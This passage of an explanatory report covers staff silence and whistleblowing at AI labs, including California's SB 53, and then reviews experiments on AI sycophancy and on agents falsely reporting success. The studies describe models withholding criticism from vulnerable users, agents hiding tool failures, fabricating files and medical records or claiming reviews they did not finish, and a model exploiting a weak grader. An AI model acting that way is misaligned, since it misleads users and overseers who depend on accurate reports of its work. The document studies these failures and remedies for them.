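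The case is also hard to treat as a warning that never reached OpenAI's leaders, because they evidently knew about the problem. One of the researchers' main concerns was that the company's newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Balesni had discussed work on this with board members and senior executives, and the letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist describing the trend in similar terms.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues worry most about the effects of the dismissals. They write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal last month is now a sacking offence, everyone has to guess what is allowed. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because whether employees speak up depends on what they believe happened, and OpenAI's brief explanation leaves them free to assume the worst. Wang's account could be especially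 discouraging. If staff believe that she promptly reported her own mistake and lost her job over it, they may keep quiet about theirs, which people are reluctant to admit in any case.

However, the evidence for this chilling effect comes from three people with a grievance. Nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff, and some of them may think the company was right to enforce its rules.

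### Staff who speak openly

AI lab employees as a group do not seem especially reluctant to speak up. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

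But the letter is a weak test of the mum effect, because signing it is easier than telling a manager that their project is unsafe. Hundreds of colleagues had signed, so nobody stood out much. The letter was about the whole industry and did not blame anyone's boss for a particular failure. The heads of AI labs may not have found it very unwelcome, since several of them have publicly called for slower development themselves.

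Evidence from after the dismissals is similar. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees were evidently arguing about this at work, so it is unlikely that they were generally keeping quiet. But they spoke to Mills anonymously, so her report can't show that they feel safe putting their names to such views.

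Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

An executive can seem out of touch because warnings arrive late or in a milder form, or because they arrive intact and fail to convince. Executives' public statements don't show which explanation is right, because someone can accept that advanced AI is dangerous in general and still not know that a particular test recently went badly. Executives depend on employees to pass specific news like this up through the company, and it is more likely than a general warning to embarrass someone along the way.

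### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, is meant to give employees another way to pass on such news. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

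Anonymity addresses the fear of being judged or punished, but it works less well in a small team, where a manager may be able to guess who made the report. The company must also send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done. This should help people who keep quiet because they think nobody will act, and it makes a report harder to ignore.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. This deals with managers who soften or block bad news, because a report no longer has to pass through each of them. In the earlier example with four levels of management, the report would bypass the whole chain.

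Quarterly reports can arrive too late, though. Only about six and a half weeks passed between the late-May observation at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face, so directors might not have read about the agents' messages until afterward. SB 53 also sets a high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off would have had nothing to report under this definition. The law also cannot make directors agree with the warnings they read.

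SB 53 also forbids companies from retaliating against these employees for reporting such dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so the provision would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account is entirely accurate.

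Staff also have to know about a channel and trust it, and outsiders can judge it only if they can read the rules. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, of the seven AI companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had done so after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. A published policy makes it easier to hold a company to its promises, but the dismissals show that staff and employers can still disagree about what the rules allow.

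### Who leaves a record

All three cases come from OpenAI, which has published unusually detailed accounts of two of its failures and which journalists watch closely. A lab that disclosed less would look better, so these cases don't show that OpenAI is the worst offender.

Case reports make silence look rarer than it is, because people who stay silent usually leave no record, unlike those who speak up in emails, letters and interviews. The late-May observation came to light only because the breach forced OpenAI to search its records. Case reports also omit most warnings that worked, because problems that managers fix in time rarely make the news.

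Publicly known cases could make ignored warnings look much more common than they are, and silence much rarer. Suppose that staff at a hypothetical lab notice 100 problems. They report 40 and keep quiet about the other 60, and leaders act on 30 of the reports and ignore 10. If the public hears about five of the ignored warnings, one of the successful ones and one of the silences, ignored warnings will make up five of the seven known cases and silence only one, when their true shares are 10% and 60%.

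From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised yearly figures on the reports the office receives from AI lab employees. These figures will be useful, but they will cover only people who spoke up. To find people who stayed silent, an auditor would have to pick incidents at random from a lab's logs and ask who had known about each one and whom they had told.

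## Experiments on AI systems that flatter users or hide failures

A chatbot that praises a weak essay and an AI agent that wrongly reports a job as finished both make things sound better than they are, but the behaviours differ, and so does the evidence on them. Sycophancy includes undue agreement as well as flattery, so it requires a user who has a view or a piece of work to praise. False success is an agent's report that it completed a task when it did not. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps with tools, such as a file reader, and then reports the result. The report is about the agent's own work, so false success can occur even when the user has expressed no opinion. Sycophancy is more like the students' comments to the art student, and false success is more like an optimistic status report on a failing software project.

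### How preference training can produce flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, or reward. The developer adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters tend to pick pleasing answers over frank ones, the chatbot becomes more flattering, even if nobody intended it.

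The following example uses invented numbers to show how large an effect a mild preference can have. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan and the chatbot can give only a pleasing answer or a frank one, each equally likely before training. Raters choose the pleasing answer 60% of the time. Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the odds of choosing one answer over another equal *e* raised to the difference in their rewards. Under that assumption, the pleasing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

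In the standard objective, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and β is the weight of the penalty. For two answers, the best solution is:

new odds = old odds × *e*^(reward gap / β)

If the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer before training and β = 0.1, the odds after training are about 58 to 1 in favour of the pleasing answer. Raters chose the frank answer 40% of the time, but the trained chatbot would give it less than 2% of the time.

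This example simplifies real training, in which chatbots have countless possible answers, reward models predict raters imperfectly, and developers stop before training reaches the best solution. The result also depends heavily on β, and a weight of 0.5 would give odds of only 2.25 to 1. If raters preferred frankness 60% of the time, the same arithmetic at the original weight would make the chatbot almost always frank. The example shows that training can amplify a taste for flattery, but not that raters have that taste. Some users liked the flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that some people do.

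### Verdicts on a stranger and on the user

DePaulo and Bell compared what people thought of a painting with what they told the painter. The nearest equivalent for AI is an experiment by Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from another where people share unpopular opinions. They first presented each post to seven models as an unnamed narrator's account, asked for a verdict in five wordings, and took each model's majority answer. They then sent each model the same post as if the user had written it.

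One poster had served on a jury, recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model judging the poster as a third party called this highly unethical and a severe breach of a juror's duty. When the poster was the user, the model replied that it must have been a surprising experience and that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

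Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts when it addressed the user, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. The reverse was rare. Claude never blamed a user it had cleared as a narrator, and Llama did so for 4% of such posts.

However, the conditions differed in the request as well as the audience. The researchers asked for an evaluation of the narrator, but sent the user's post without a question. A model may not have offered a verdict because nobody asked for one, and the scoring counted an answer that implied no blame as favourable. Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing question rather than the audience.

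The second part of the experiment avoids this problem because the post was always the user's own. Li and colleagues added a note that the user had recently been feeling one of seven emotions. Loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Even joy had an effect, so part of the rise may come from any mention of feelings, which could make the conversation seem to call for support. But loneliness had a larger effect, which suggests that models are most lenient with users who seem vulnerable, and these users may also most need a frank answer.

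On the unpopular opinions, models rarely went from disagreement to full agreement. They more often conceded that the user had a point or took no position. Negative emotions made taking no position much more common. When the user was distressed, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 57.9 percentage points, although GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 opinions. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. It is more like the silence of the messengers who met Glenn Lester than the praise that the art student heard, and users may find it harder to notice than praise.

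### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, produced sycophancy without preference training or any raters. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

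The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as writing "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

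Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. So the warm style, rather than the extra training, seems to be responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that comfort and softened truths often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. However, they checked only 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals, so some rewrites may have become less accurate as well as warmer.

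### Agents that report work they did not do

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly compare AI agents to employees in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They cite research on subordinates who hide problems from their superiors, and ask whether agents do the same to users. They define upward deception, regardless of motive, as a final report that indicates success when the record of the agent's actions shows failure. They tested agents based on 11 models on 200 tasks, each with an obstacle that an honest agent should have reported.

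| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader was broken | Did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Did not report the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failure | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
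| | Made up the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| | Made up the file | 45% | 0–70% |

In one case, an agent used its own program to look for the dose of a medicine. The program printed that it had found none, but the agent still gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In other cases, agents invented entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names and analysed them as if they were genuine. The zeros in the last two rows are GPT-5's results. GPT-5 often created stand-in files too but labelled them as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest. It also judged all the agents' answers, including its own, so its good result should be read with some caution.

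Guo and colleagues built these obstacles deliberately, and such failures may be rarer in normal use. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 existing runs of a customer-service test. In these runs, agents based on eight families of models changed flights, processed returns or fixed phone problems for a simulated customer, and a database showed whether each agent had done the job. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and wrongly claimed success in 616 of them, or about 6% of all runs.

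False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may be an easy remedy, but Advani doesn't claim that they caused the difference, because the 3% comes from 15 cases in a single domain that differs from the others in more than one way. If checking does help, the reason may be that it gives the agent new information, rather than that the agent fears being caught. For example, a customer's reply that the phone still doesn't work may be enough for the agent to correct an honest mistake.

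Using a second AI model to catch false reports worked poorly. When the best AI judge flagged a tenth of the runs for review, it caught 13% of the false claims of success, while a simple program trained on word frequencies caught 72%. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. An executive who relies on the tone of a status report could make the same mistake.

The problem persists in newer models. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of documents or code. Nothing was broken, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They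 gave misleading final reports in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, claiming a complete review in 52.8% and leaving the gap undisclosed in 27.5%.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. The tasks were demanding by design, so the 80.4% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. But unlike Guo and colleagues' agents, these agents could have done everything the user asked.

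Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. Alternatively, agents may have trained on tasks so easy that they always did what they reported, so training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

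### Concealment or plain error

Some false reports may be mistakes about what happened rather than attempts to hide it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash questions it could answer only by using a tool, such as one about the balance of a fictional bank account, and having every tool return something unusable. The researchers counted 14.1% of the answers to 688 questions as dishonest, meaning that the model stated a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one.

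The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled the failure. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when it reported success and blanked out the value. This looks more like failing to notice a problem than reluctance to admit one. The definition of dishonesty also covers answers that repeat garbled or blanked-out text as if it were the value, which would be an unlikely way to hide a failure.

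Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction that listed what counted as a failed retrieval and required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Instructions that only told the model to check the tool's output reduced the rate to between 4.5% and 6.5%, so giving the model an explicit alternative to answering seems to help. Most of this evidence comes from one model, although the instruction also reduced dishonest answers under the prompts of three widely used agent programs.

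However, models do not always report failures honestly, even when the failures are visible. In Zhu, Xie and colleagues' *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models received 100 requests and a record showing that the tool they needed had failed. They still claimed success in 22.8% of responses. A general instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a required form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. Responses also became more useful, so the models were not just refusing to help.

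The first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested made the false claims mostly when a request forced them to choose between fixed answers, where the rate was 85%, or asked them to conceal the failure. They made almost none in response to neutral requests. The tasks also differed between these types of request, so the wording may not be the only cause. But the pattern fits another result from Guo and colleagues, whose broken tools also often returned error messages. When they stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models they retested. Many agents may hide failures because the request leaves no obvious place to report them.

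### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to change the training incentive, which better instructions leave in place. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a further message prompts it for a confession, which lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting to a shortcut.

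A company could try something similar by promising that no employee will suffer for reporting their own mistake. Employees would have to believe the promise, whereas a model is trained on the actual rewards. But the separation between confessions and penalties would weaken if developers later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. This figure appears to be a share of all responses rather than of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

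OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that the model could fool. As the model exploited the grader, its main answers became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. OpenAI thinks an honest account is easier to produce than a convincing false one. The experiment was small, and confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

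### Testing the comparison with people

To closely parallel the mum effect, an experiment needs to show that the bad news was available to the model, since a false report may otherwise be an error. It also needs to show that the audience changed what the model reported, because the model may give the same false report to any recipient.

| Experiment | Was the bad news available? | Did the audience vary? |
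|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes, the model gave a critical verdict elsewhere | Yes, most cleanly in the comparison of emotions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Often, since models got some questions right until the user suggested a wrong answer | Yes, in beliefs, emotions and attitude to the model |
| Guo and colleagues | Often, in error messages | No |
| Advani | Not always clear | Only between different kinds of task |
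| Smyth and colleagues | Yes, in the record of files opened | No |
| Sethi and colleagues | Clearly only when the tool signalled failure | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, the failure was visible | Only in the pressure users applied, on different tasks |

The comparison with the mum effect works much better for sycophancy than for false reports of success. Even in sycophancy, the unwelcome answer is "available" only in the sense that the model can produce it in other circumstances. The model need not have formed a judgement and then suppressed it.

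The word "upward" describes who receives an agent's report, but none of these studies tested whether the recipient affects what the agent reports. A direct test would ask an agent that had failed a task to report the failed attempt to a hopeful user, a neutral log and another agent, separately. If all three reports made the same false claim, reluctance to disappoint someone would be a poor explanation. Confessions come closest to such a test, because models use them to admit things they hid in the main answer, but OpenAI trained the models to admit such things.

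There is some evidence that rank affects models' behaviour. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which researchers assigned six models roles such as manager and employee. The models in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests. These results show deference, which is different from hiding a failure from a boss.

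A model can show the mum effect without feeling fear or sympathy, because the term describes a pattern of behaviour. Psychologists still disagree about the motives behind it in people, but the motives matter when choosing a remedy. Adding a box for failure to a form is unlikely to make a frightened employee honest, whereas a similar change nearly eliminated models' false reports in two of these experiments.

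### "Complacent" or "sycophantic"

Some researchers think that even the word "sycophancy" attributes too much to a model. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage, and that language models have no interests to advance. They prefer "complacent", meaning that a model tends to go along with the user because its training data, rewards and design favour agreement. In their view, only people can be sycophantic, including developers who make a chatbot agreeable to keep its users. They want the new term to direct blame and remedies towards those people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, similarly suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure how people perceive the model's answers.

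One reply is that sycophancy can be defined without reference to motive. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call an answer sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less truthful or less likely to correct the user. Researchers can check all three conditions without knowing anything about a model's inner life. A sympathetic answer that still corrects the user is not sycophantic under this definition, because it does not meet the third condition.

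"Complacent" also has problems. In ordinary English it suggests self-satisfaction, which is also a state of mind, and passivity, which fits poorly with a model that condemns a juror's conduct in one conversation and excuses it in another. Germani and Spitale could answer that the model is just sensitive to the user's framing, which they propose as a measure of complacency. But they are right that "sycophantic" can mislead. A reader who pictures a scheming flatterer may look for the cause in the model's character, when the raters' choices and the developer's rewards are easier to inspect and change.

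Neither word describes false success very well. The agents that skipped files had no user opinion to agree with, and they reported their own actions incorrectly.
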